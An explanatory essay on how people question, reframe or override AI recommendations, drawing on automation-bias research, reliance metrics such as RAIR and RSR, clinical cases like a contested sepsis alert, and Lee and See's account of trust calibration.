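# What helps people question, reframe or override AI recommendations: trust calibration, cognitive diversity, ethical literacy and interactive interfaces

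## What interpretive awareness means and where the idea comes from

Interpretive awareness is a person's readiness and ability to interpret and check the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system rather than simply accept it. It matters wherever software advises and a person decides, as when a hospital system flags a patient, a scoring tool marks a loan applicant as high-risk, or a flight computer recommends shutting down an engine. In *Rethinking Business Continuity*, a study of crisis management in Italian firms, Lo Conte, Sancetta and Antonini (2025) named four conditions that they thought fostered it: trust calibration, cognitive diversity, ethical literacy and interactive interfaces. By then, psychologists had spent more than thirty years studying how people take automated advice, using other terms.

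### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospital protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were not working properly. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. An earlier news report, IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing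 back*, says instead that the physician stepped in and the woman received a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital would not comment on the case but told Scientific American that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

Hart questioned the recommendation when he examined the patient and brought up the catheter with his superior. Questioning an output means asking whether it holds in the case at hand, and the answer can be yes. If he had found no catheter, he would presumably have started the fluids.

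Reframing an output means changing the question, assumptions or context used to interpret it, without necessarily rejecting it. Under the protocol, the woman was a sepsis case who needed fluid. Hart saw a woman with low blood pressure whose kidneys could not clear fluid, which could be true even if the alert was correct. Neither account records whether she had sepsis. The only problem may have been that the protocol called for the standard dose after an alert.

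An override is a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, and here the physician made it. Hart's refusal delayed the fluids, but he did not decide what the patient would get instead. The override goes further in the ending with dopamine, which replaces the recommended treatment, than in the one with a slow infusion, which keeps the treatment but changes the rate.

It is unclear whether this was a corrective override, one that replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision. Hart believed, on good clinical grounds, that the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication, but nobody knows what the standard dose would have done to her. Stories of this kind generally have that weakness, and magazines tend to publish those in which the doubter looks right.

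### From a property of models to a capability of people

Hart was exercising what Lo Conte and colleagues call critical interpretability, the "human capability to critically assess, contextualize, and, when necessary, reframe or override" what an AI system recommends, under pressure and uncertainty. In machine learning, interpretability usually means how well a person can follow the way a model gets from its inputs to its output. Engineers improve it by building a simpler model or adding explanations to a complicated one. Lo Conte and colleagues focus instead on how people make sense of algorithms. They see interpretation as a continuing act of judgement that draws on ethics and knowledge of the situation as much as on knowledge of the model.

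On this view, interpretation can fail even when an alert comes with a full explanation, because the nurse may have no time to read it or may not feel entitled to disagree. Interpretation can also succeed without an explanation. The decisive fact in Henderson was a catheter, which a description of how the model works would probably not have included.

The definition depends largely on the words "when necessary", though, and doesn't explain how to recognise the necessary cases. Someone who often overrides AI recommendations could therefore pass for a critical interpreter even if they do it badly. The paper also first treats the concept as a human capability, but later as an interaction between features of the AI (such as explainability), the design of the organisation and people's interpretive work. If good tools and good training are part of the capability, it makes little sense to ask whether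 they produce it. Interpretive awareness is more useful for studying their effects because it is a quality of the person, which the surrounding conditions may raise, lower or leave unchanged.

### The four conditions and their support

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. Someone with well-calibrated trust should check the system where it tends to fail and save the effort elsewhere. Cognitive diversity means differences among group members in knowledge, perspective and ways of solving problems, which should make it more likely that someone notices what the others miss. Ethical literacy is the ability to notice, name and reason about ethical problems in an AI output or its use, so that a person can object to a recommendation that is accurate but unfair. Interactivity is the extent to which users can query, test, alter or respond to a system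 instead of only reading its output. This gives them a way to pursue their doubts.

All four factors are plausible, but the list comes from the paper's literature review, not from its case studies of ten firms. Lo Conte and colleagues write that the four "are found to be essential" in fostering interpretive awareness, and they cite two articles. They credit a 2021 article on explainability and interactivity in high-stress work to Grundner and Neuhofer, and a 2023 article on the risks of human-AI collaboration to Papagiannidis and colleagues. Searches for both titles found neither article. *The bright and dark sides of artificial intelligence* (Grundner and Neuhofer, 2021), which the searches did find, is about tourist destinations. The CV of Papagiannidis (2025) does not include the 2023 title among the journal articles it lists from 2010 onwards.

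Calling the four conditions "essential" implies that people who lack any one of them will fail to question AI, which is more than most experiments could establish. Without a traceable study behind it, the list amounts to four hypotheses, each of which has to be judged on other evidence. That evidence also has to show whether people make better decisions, since a condition could lead them to question AI more without improving what they decide.

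### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is acting on its advice. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which students trusted an automated aid less than it deserved but still relied on it when they should not have. Eighty undergraduates performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with the aid, which announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and other instruments were always right. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and on average the students followed it 3.92 times. Only one student never did, and 23.1% did so every time. When asked how accurate the aid's directives had been, the students answered about 82% on average, but the true figure was 94%. Correcting their estimate upwards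 would hardly have made them check the instruments more.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence against it. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) gave an early demonstration by comparing electronic checklists with the traditional paper one in a simulated engine shutdown. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that in the study's engine-fire scenario, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With the traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so only the 50-point difference can be attributed to the automated checklist. Mosier and colleagues suggested that a checklist displaying the state of the aircraft encourages crews to read the checklist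 instead of checking the aircraft itself, so they gather less information.

The classic definition followed in 1998. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong cue, as the pilots did with the engine, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Skitka's students made many errors of both kinds. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18.

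Two results from the 1998 experiment, which put professional pilots through simulated flights, bear on interpretive awareness. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to create accountability experimentally had no significant effect, so the link may only mean that careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check. Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any research that relies on asking people how they handled an AI's advice, including interviews with crisis managers.

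Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people follow bad advice without looking at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they look at the evidence and defer anyway. A reminder to check may help people who have not looked, but it offers much less to those who have looked, reached the right answer and then given it up.

Their evidence for the strong form comes partly from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Players in a trust game first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and some then received advice to cooperate. Among those who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert.

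One objection to calling this bias is that a person who is unsure of their own judgement, and has had good experience with the system, may be quite rational to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on what the system can do, regardless of the user's confidence. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has seen too few applicants with irregular incomes, but accepts its verdict on one of them anyway. Their reply seems right when the person knows of a specific weakness. When they know of none, deferring may have been reasonable even if it turns out badly, and it takes a series of decisions to tell whether their way of relying on the system is biased.

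### Why both errors matter

People also reject advice they should follow. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount, avoid or override algorithmic advice after seeing the system make mistakes, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Ignoring a bad system is not algorithm aversion in this sense. Appropriate reliance therefore means avoiding both over-reliance, which is following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice.

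The harm from over-reliance is more familiar. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had seen that the system was unreliable.

Under-reliance gets fewer headlines because the people it harms are those a good alert would have helped. In sepsis care at UC San Diego Health, for example, a system called COMPOSER monitors more than 150 variables per patient and alerts a nurse, who examines the patient and can take the concern to a physician. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports on a study of 6,217 adults with sepsis in two emergency departments, before and after the system's introduction. Its use was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis,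 or 1.9 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the influence of other improvements over the same period, but if even part of the effect is real, a nurse who routinely dismisses such alerts is putting patients at risk.

Another alert left less to the discretion of staff because it called a hospital's rapid response team automatically. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of the system by Nahass and colleagues. The team responded more often and fewer inpatients died, although this too is only an association.

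Checking a recommendation takes time from other work, even when the final decision is right. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. The figure is one nurse's estimate, and Kaiser Permanente says it tests and monitors its tools rigorously.

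The benefits of deferring to AI can come close to the harms, as they did in a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues use as their main example of strong automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. They gave up a correct evaluation for a wrong one in 38 of those cases and became more accurate in the other 29. A rule that experts must always keep their first estimate would have prevented the 38 errors but lost the 29 improvements, a net gain of nine estimates in 560.

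## How questioning, reframing and overriding are measured

Rosbach and colleagues had each pathologist make an estimate before seeing the AI's, so they could identify 38 correct evaluations that the pathologists gave up after seeing the advice. If the AI's estimate had been on the screen from the start, the researchers could not have told which of the 560 answers the advice had changed.

### Deciding twice

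In what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, a participant decides on a case, sees the advice, and then decides again. The researchers already know the right answer, so they can check whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision were each right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them used this design.

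In a one-step design, the participant sees the case and the advice together and decides once. A participant who agrees with the AI may have deferred to it, or may have reached the same answer without its help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) excludes from its measures of appropriate reliance every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because such cases do not clearly show reliance.

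A one-step experiment can still show that advice has an effect if a control group decides without it, as in Skitka's flight simulation. But comparing group averages doesn't identify which decisions the advice changed, and harmful changes can cancel out helpful ones.

The two-step design, which asks people to decide before they see the AI's advice, may make them look more independent than they would be with the tools they actually use. Asking for a first decision is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can see or accept the AI's recommendation. It may also make them more committed to an answer they would otherwise have changed easily. At work, an alert often arrives before the nurse or loan officer has formed an opinion.

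### One person, 200 cases

Suppose someone makes 200 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 160 of them. Before seeing the advice, the person is right in 100 of those 160 cases and in 24 of the other 40. That makes 124 right answers, or 62%.

The person and the AI initially disagree in 84 of the 200 cases. The AI is right in 60 and the person in 24. After seeing the advice, the person switches to the AI's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right, and keeps their own answer in 12 of the 24 where it is wrong. If the person never changes an answer that matches the AI's, the 200 cases divide as follows.

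| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Cases | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 100 | Kept a right answer that the AI shared |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Switched to right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Rejected right advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Rejected wrong advice (a corrective override) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
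| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | Kept a wrong answer that the AI shared |

The person finishes with 157 right answers, or 78.5%. That is better than the 62% they managed alone, but slightly worse than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every AI recommendation.

Researchers would describe this person with several measures, and the results differ a good deal.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
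|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 173 ÷ 200 = 86.5% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 57 ÷ 84 = 68% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 15 ÷ 160 = 9% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right | 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 |
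| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong | 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5 |

The agreement rate of 86.5% overstates how much the person deferred to the AI, because in 116 of the 173 agreements they had picked the same answer before the AI gave its own. The switch rate excludes those cases, but it counts the 45 changes that corrected a mistake together with the 12 that created one.

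For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Suppose a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 55%. The pathologist has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.75. If the true share is 42%, the first estimate was more accurate, but the weight doesn't show this. Because the formula uses absolute values, a pathologist who moved away from the advice and settled on 25% would also score 0.75. In a yes-or-no task, the weight can only be 0 or 1 when the person and the AI initially disagree, so its average is again the switch rate.

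RAIR and RSR are meant to measure whether people can tell good advice from bad. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that both would ideally equal 1, meaning that the person always accepts advice that corrects them and always rejects advice that misleads them. The person in the example does fairly well on RAIR but no better than chance on RSR.

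These measures can be hard to compare across studies because researchers disagree about what to count, including errors like the 16 that the person shared with the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the competing classifications. The traditional one treats a shared error as over-reliance, while the one built around RAIR and RSR gives it no label because there was no disagreement to resolve. Someone who reached a wrong answer alone was not relying on the AI at that point, but the AI's agreement may have stopped them from reconsidering.

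The denominator also varies. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for over-reliance that divides the right answers people abandoned by all the initial disagreements. For the person in the example, this gives 12 out of 84, or 14%, instead of 70%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who found them in separate papers would think they described two very different people.

### When an override pays

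The person in the example overrides the AI 27 times. Twelve of these overrides correct an AI error and 15 replace a right answer with a wrong one. Their accuracy follows directly from those two numbers:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{AI's accuracy} + \frac{\text{corrective overrides} - \text{harmful overrides}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

In this case that is 80% plus (12 − 15) ÷ 200, or 78.5%. In a yes-or-no task, overriding therefore improves on always accepting the AI's advice only if more than half of the overrides correct AI errors. Here 44% do. The person would have matched the AI's accuracy by accepting right advice three more times or rejecting wrong advice three more times.

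With a hit rate of 44%, the person picked out AI errors considerably better than chance, since the AI was wrong in only 20% of all cases and in 29% of those where the two disagreed at first. That still wasn't good enough to beat the AI's 80% accuracy.

Suppose a training course teaches this person to trust their own judgment more. They resist wrong advice in 18 of the 24 cases, up from 12, but accept right advice in only 30 of the 60 cases, down from 45. RSR rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and over-reliance falls from 70% to 55%. A study that used only these two measures would report a success, even though the person now gets 148 cases right instead of 157 and their accuracy drops to 74%.

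*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared different roles for an AI adviser with real users. Casting the AI as a devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. An intervention that makes people question AI more has to help them reject wrong advice and still let them accept right advice, and cases where the AI is right are usually more common.

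The one-half threshold applies to yes-or-no tasks in which all mistakes are equally serious. A doctor choosing among 20 diagnoses can correctly reject the AI's diagnosis and still choose another wrong one, which doesn't improve accuracy. If only half of the doctor's overrides of wrong advice lead to the right diagnosis, more than two thirds of all overrides must be of wrong advice for the doctor to be more accurate than the AI.

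The threshold can move much further when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If wrongly dismissing a sepsis alert does nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, a nurse who dismisses alerts has to be right more than 90% of the time to do more good than harm. When following wrong advice would be catastrophic and stopping to check does little harm, overriding can be worthwhile even if most overrides are unnecessary. One could defend Hart's refusal in Henderson on these grounds without knowing what the standard dose would have done.

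Accuracy alone also does not distinguish between two kinds of loss. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from relying on AI too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The person in the example scored 1.5 points lower than they would have by accepting every AI recommendation. They could have reached 92% by resolving every disagreement correctly, because either they or the AI had the right answer in 184 of the 200 cases. Telling them to trust the AI more would recover at most the 1.5 points. Recovering the other 12 would require better information about when the AI is wrong, and some of those points may be impossible for anyone to recover. Guo and colleagues therefore use a more realistic benchmark, the result a rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task.

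### What more accurate AI does to the value of an override

The example resembles what researchers have often found. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

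That analysis is now partly out of date, since it covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), adds new studies automatically as they appear. In October 2026, its estimate of the shortfall was 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the shortfall has grown, but it does show that the shortfall persists.

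It is hard for a person and an AI together to beat the better of the two working alone. A hospital whose doctors would otherwise work without AI may care more about whether it improves their decisions, as it did in the example, where accuracy rose from 62% to 78.5%. But for judging whether people should override AI more often, the AI's own accuracy is the right comparison, because accepting its advice is always an option.

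Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in Science in October 2026, compared the company's AI system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both started from the patient's first complaint and chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system was correct in 80.3% and the physicians in 46.8%.

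The study compared physicians with the AI, so it did not measure their overrides, but its figures limit how useful overriding could have been. Even if the physicians had been right in every difficult case the system got wrong, they alone would have been right in 16.8% of the difficult cases, and the system alone in 63.9%. A physician who always insisted on their own diagnosis would then have made nearly four harmful overrides for each corrective one. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives a ratio of 2.7 to one. The real ratios were probably worse, because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for physicians as well.

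Physicians could do better by acting on only some of their disagreements with the system. But to benefit overall, they would have to know quite reliably which ones were worth pursuing, and feeling confident may not be enough.

These ratios don't carry straight over to a hospital ward, because the physicians were generalists facing some of the hardest published cases, and they couldn't examine the patients in a simulation. Hart overrode the AI because he looked at the patient and found a catheter, not because he was better at interpreting the same data. As AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder to justify an override based on a different reading of the same facts, but an override based on a fact the system lacks keeps much more of its value.

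### Who the measurements come from

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies in their review by three views of reliance. Ten studies take the traditional view, comparing the advice with the final decision and counting errors in both directions. Another ten take the appropriateness view, also using the person's first decision to calculate RAIR and RSR. The last two take the dominance view, asking whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

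The same behavior can have different names. When a person who is wrong receives correct advice and switches to it, this counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional view and as "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. When comparing studies, it is safer to check what the researchers counted than to go by the names.

Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. An intervention that makes users reject more AI advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance, so measuring only the first can make it look more helpful than it is. Some of the studies that didn't measure under-reliance used RAIR, which captures much of the same behavior, but Raees and Papangelis still conclude that the field somewhat neglects the rejection of good advice.

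The review's sample also makes measurement in the field look better than it is. The review started with 729 search results and kept only peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, excluding those that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Much other research on AI advice can't show whether a change of mind was helpful or harmful.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly people recruited online to do small paid tasks. The average study had about 309 participants, and the tasks included classifying birds, judging hotel reviews and solving mazes. In about 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI.

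Novices are cheap to recruit, and a researcher can give hundreds of them the same cases under controlled conditions. But they have little knowledge to help them catch an AI's mistakes and little reason to care about them, so they could rely on AI more than professionals would. Professionals may instead trust their own judgement too much, and experiments with novices are poorly suited to detecting that error.

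### What influence measures add

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), tested a set of measures by reanalysing four medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the participants they list for the four studies add up to 314.

Their main addition is the influence index, which measures how much closer people move to the AI's answers after seeing them. It is the agreement between the final decisions and the AI minus the agreement between the first decisions and the AI, with both corrected for chance agreement. An index of zero means the advice brought the clinicians no closer to the AI.

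| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | AI-supported decisions per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 80% | 71% | 0.00 | 19 |
| Spine X-ray | 7 | 78% | 72% | 0.27 | 6 |
| Heart ECG | 21 | 70% | 79% | 0.18 | 5 |
| Endoscopy | 274 | 80% | 81% | 0.13 | 12 |

The MRI and X-ray studies have almost the same agreement rate, and anyone who went by that would conclude that radiologists and orthopaedists used the AI in much the same way. In fact the orthopaedists moved a long way towards its answers and the radiologists hardly moved. Most of the radiologists' agreement came from cases in which they had already made the same diagnosis. (A breakdown of the MRI study by type of user gives small positive values, from 0.03 to 0.18, so it is safer to say that the AI had little influence than that it had none.)

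The radiologists almost never gave up a right diagnosis because of the AI, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer far more often than they accepted the correction. Campagner and colleagues call this self-anchoring bias and measure it with an odds ratio, where values well above 1 mean that people mostly reject corrections. The ratio was 6.94 for the radiologists and 0.20 for the orthopaedists.

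On their own, the radiologists were right 79% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI, which may explain why they did not regard it highly. An equally accurate AI can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make the radiologists more aware of how the AI could help them. The evidence for such a campaign is limited, because the estimate of one avoided error per 19 decisions is rough, and in every subgroup of the MRI study the effect on accuracy was compatible with no effect.

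The influence index rises when people follow the AI, whether the advice is right or wrong, so a persuasive system that misled everyone would score very well. Campagner and colleagues therefore add a second measure, appropriate influence, which assesses whether people relied on the advice appropriately more often than they would have by chance.

This measure was, oddly, negative in three of the four studies, including the X-ray study, where having the AI's advice halved the odds of a wrong diagnosis. This is probably because of how the measure treats agreement. When a clinician and the AI both give the right answer from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident. If a radiologist was right and already completely confident, the case can't count. A low value may therefore partly reflect experts who were already sure of the right answer.

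The X-ray results also come from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, too few to support general claims about the specialty. The comparison with the MRI study is most useful for showing that an agreement rate can hide opposite behaviour.

### Measuring at work

Experimenters choose cases with known answers. In a workplace, people usually don't know at the time whether the AI was right, and sometimes they never find out, so researchers and managers there rely on other methods.

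The most obvious measure is an override log, which compares what the system recommended with what staff did. Logs cover thousands of decisions with real stakes, and they can show which recommendations people override and how this changes over months. But a log is a one-step design, so it records that a loan officer accepted a score but not whether the officer agreed with it or gave in to it. A falling override rate might mean that the AI has improved, that staff have learned when to trust it, or that they are too busy to question it.

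Logs also depend on how an override is defined. In the Henderson case, a slow infusion might be recorded as compliance with the protocol, and Hart's refusal might not appear, since the treatment order came from the physician.

Judging whether an override was right is even harder, because the decision removes the evidence needed to judge it, as it did in Henderson. A bank that rejects an applicant against the AI's advice never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Expert reviewers can reassess a sample of decisions afterwards, but the sample needs to include recommendations that staff accepted, because a review of overrides alone would miss wrong advice that everyone followed.

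Seeding errors avoids the problem of not knowing the correct answer. The researcher plants wrong recommendations among ordinary ones and counts how many people catch them. Campagner and colleagues' ECG study planted flaws in both the diagnoses and the explanations. The simulated AI gave wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases, and a cardiologist wrote its explanations, deliberately making 40% of them wrong or not quite relevant. Participants believed that the AI had generated the explanations.

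Planting errors in an AI's recommendations is the most direct test of whether people can spot its mistakes, but a hospital that planted wrong doses in live care would need a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. The frequency of errors also matters, because someone who sees one in every third case has a good reason to stay alert that someone who sees one a month lacks. A fair test also has to include correct advice that looks wrong, because otherwise people could get full marks by rejecting anything that looks strange.

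Researchers need interviews to learn why someone who had doubts didn't press them, because logs and seeded errors can't show this. An interview can reveal that a nurse noticed the catheter, mentioned it and backed down when a superior insisted. The log would not distinguish that nurse from one who noticed nothing. Interviews are much less reliable for measuring how often this happens or establishing what people saw, since people tend to remember a neater version of events, as the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study did. Interviewing people soon after the decision, with the record in front of them, should help.

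Questionnaires are cheaper and reach more people, but they measure attitudes and intentions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions. That is a sensible way to find out whether workers would want the tool, but it gives little idea of what they would do when the tool was wrong. Scales on which people rate their own ethical literacy have the same limitation.

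### Why reframing is hardly measured

RAIR, RSR and the other measures all depend on the question being fixed in advance. Each case has a right answer, the AI gives an answer, and the person accepts or rejects it. Reframing changes the question, so it can't be recorded in the table of 200 cases.

Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that a supplier will deliver within ten days. The manager accepts the forecast, but points out that the factory has stock for only six days and asks which customers can wait. This would count on every measure as following good advice, even though the most important thing the manager did was notice that the delivery date was no longer the main problem.

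Researchers can't infer reframing from the final decision, because it is compatible with any decision. Questioning is only a little easier to detect. A person who checks the advice and then accepts it makes the same decision as someone who accepts it unchecked, but researchers can often see the checking itself, such as when the person looks up an instrument reading or opens a patient record. Mosier and colleagues, for example, could observe whether their pilots double-checked the automation. Even so, Raees and Papangelis criticize studies for introducing methods to make users engage more with AI and then barely measuring how they engage.

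The choice of tasks also limits what researchers learn about questioning and reframing. Most experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used classification problems with a fixed set of answers, where participants could only accept or reject the AI's advice. The review notes that there is little research on people who can contest or change that advice. It makes a similar point about generative AI, whose output often has no single right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a crisis plan might keep two paragraphs, rewrite the objective and discard the rest. An agreement rate would be meaningless in this case, yet much everyday work with AI is now closer to this than to classifying X-rays.

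Researchers could measure reframing by asking people to write down the problem they are solving and their assumptions, before and after they see the AI's output, and having independent judges compare the two versions. They could also adapt the method of seeded errors by planting a wrong question instead of a wrong answer, for example by showing people an accurate cost forecast for a plan that a new law has just made illegal. Counting the people who noticed would measure reframing against a known right answer. But this would cover only reframings the researchers had thought of in advance, and an independent judge would still have to decide whether any others were improvements or distractions.

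## How trust is matched to the AI's reliability

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives the standard account of trust calibration, the first of the four proposed conditions. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

People tend to misuse a system when they trust it more than its capabilities justify. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When people trust a system too little, they lose its benefits, as some paper mills did when their operators rejected automated controllers.

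### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust matches a system. Calibration is how closely the level of trust corresponds to the system's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability. Trust has low resolution if a user trusts a system about equally at every task when it is excellent at some and poor at others. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or moment (temporal specificity). The Royal Majesty crew's trust lacked temporal specificity, since it apparently stayed the same after the equipment failed.

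A person can be well calibrated on average but still be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose a bank's scoring system assesses 100 loan applicants. It is right about 72 of the 80 with regular salaries (90%) but only 8 of the 20 with irregular incomes (40%), so it is right 80% of the time overall. Four loan officers use the system. Each would be right 65% of the time for both groups if they decided alone, and each follows the system whenever they trust it more than their own judgment.

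| Officer | Trust for regular salaries | Trust for irregular incomes | Average trust | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| Ben | 90% | 40% | 80% | 85 |
| Cleo | 70% | 20% | 60% | 85 |
| Dan | 60% | 60% | 60% | 65 |

Ada's average trust is exactly right, but she follows the system for everyone, including applicants with irregular incomes, whom it usually misjudges. Ben has the same average trust but makes five more right decisions because he judges the irregular incomes himself. Cleo underrates the system by 20 points throughout, but this doesn't lead her to make fewer right decisions, because she still trusts it more than herself for regular salaries and less for irregular incomes. Dan has the same average trust as Cleo, but he ignores the system and makes 20 fewer right decisions. Ada would score 1 on RAIR, which measures accepting right advice,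 and 0 on RSR, which measures resisting wrong advice. Dan's scores would be the reverse.

A general warning that lowers Ada's trust by 20 points makes her respond to advice as Dan does, while telling her that the system struggles with irregular incomes makes her respond as Ben does. Real people don't switch so sharply at a threshold, but anything that lowers their trust equally in all cases will make them reject more good advice along with the bad.

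Ben can do better than Ada only because the system's errors follow a pattern he can see. If the errors fell at random among the applicants, nobody could know in advance which scores to distrust, and the officers would have to examine the applications to find the errors. Average trust would still matter, because the officers would use it to decide how much examining was worthwhile.

### From cues to trust

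Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its record of errors. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A doctor who asks a general chatbot for a drug dose may have seen it perform well and still have reason to doubt it, because it wasn't built for that purpose.

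People also infer one kind of information from another, for example a sound method from a good record. They may do this analytically, by weighing evidence, or by analogy, by putting the system in a category such as "equipment the hospital has approved". Lee and See think feelings matter most, and describe trust as ultimately an emotional response that analysis and analogy influence.

A cue helps users trust right outputs more than wrong ones only if it differs between the two. Fluency is a poor cue because a chatbot can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. A confident tone is also a poor cue, unless the system sounds less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Past errors are a better guide to overall reliability, but they help users judge individual outputs only if users notice what the errors have in common.

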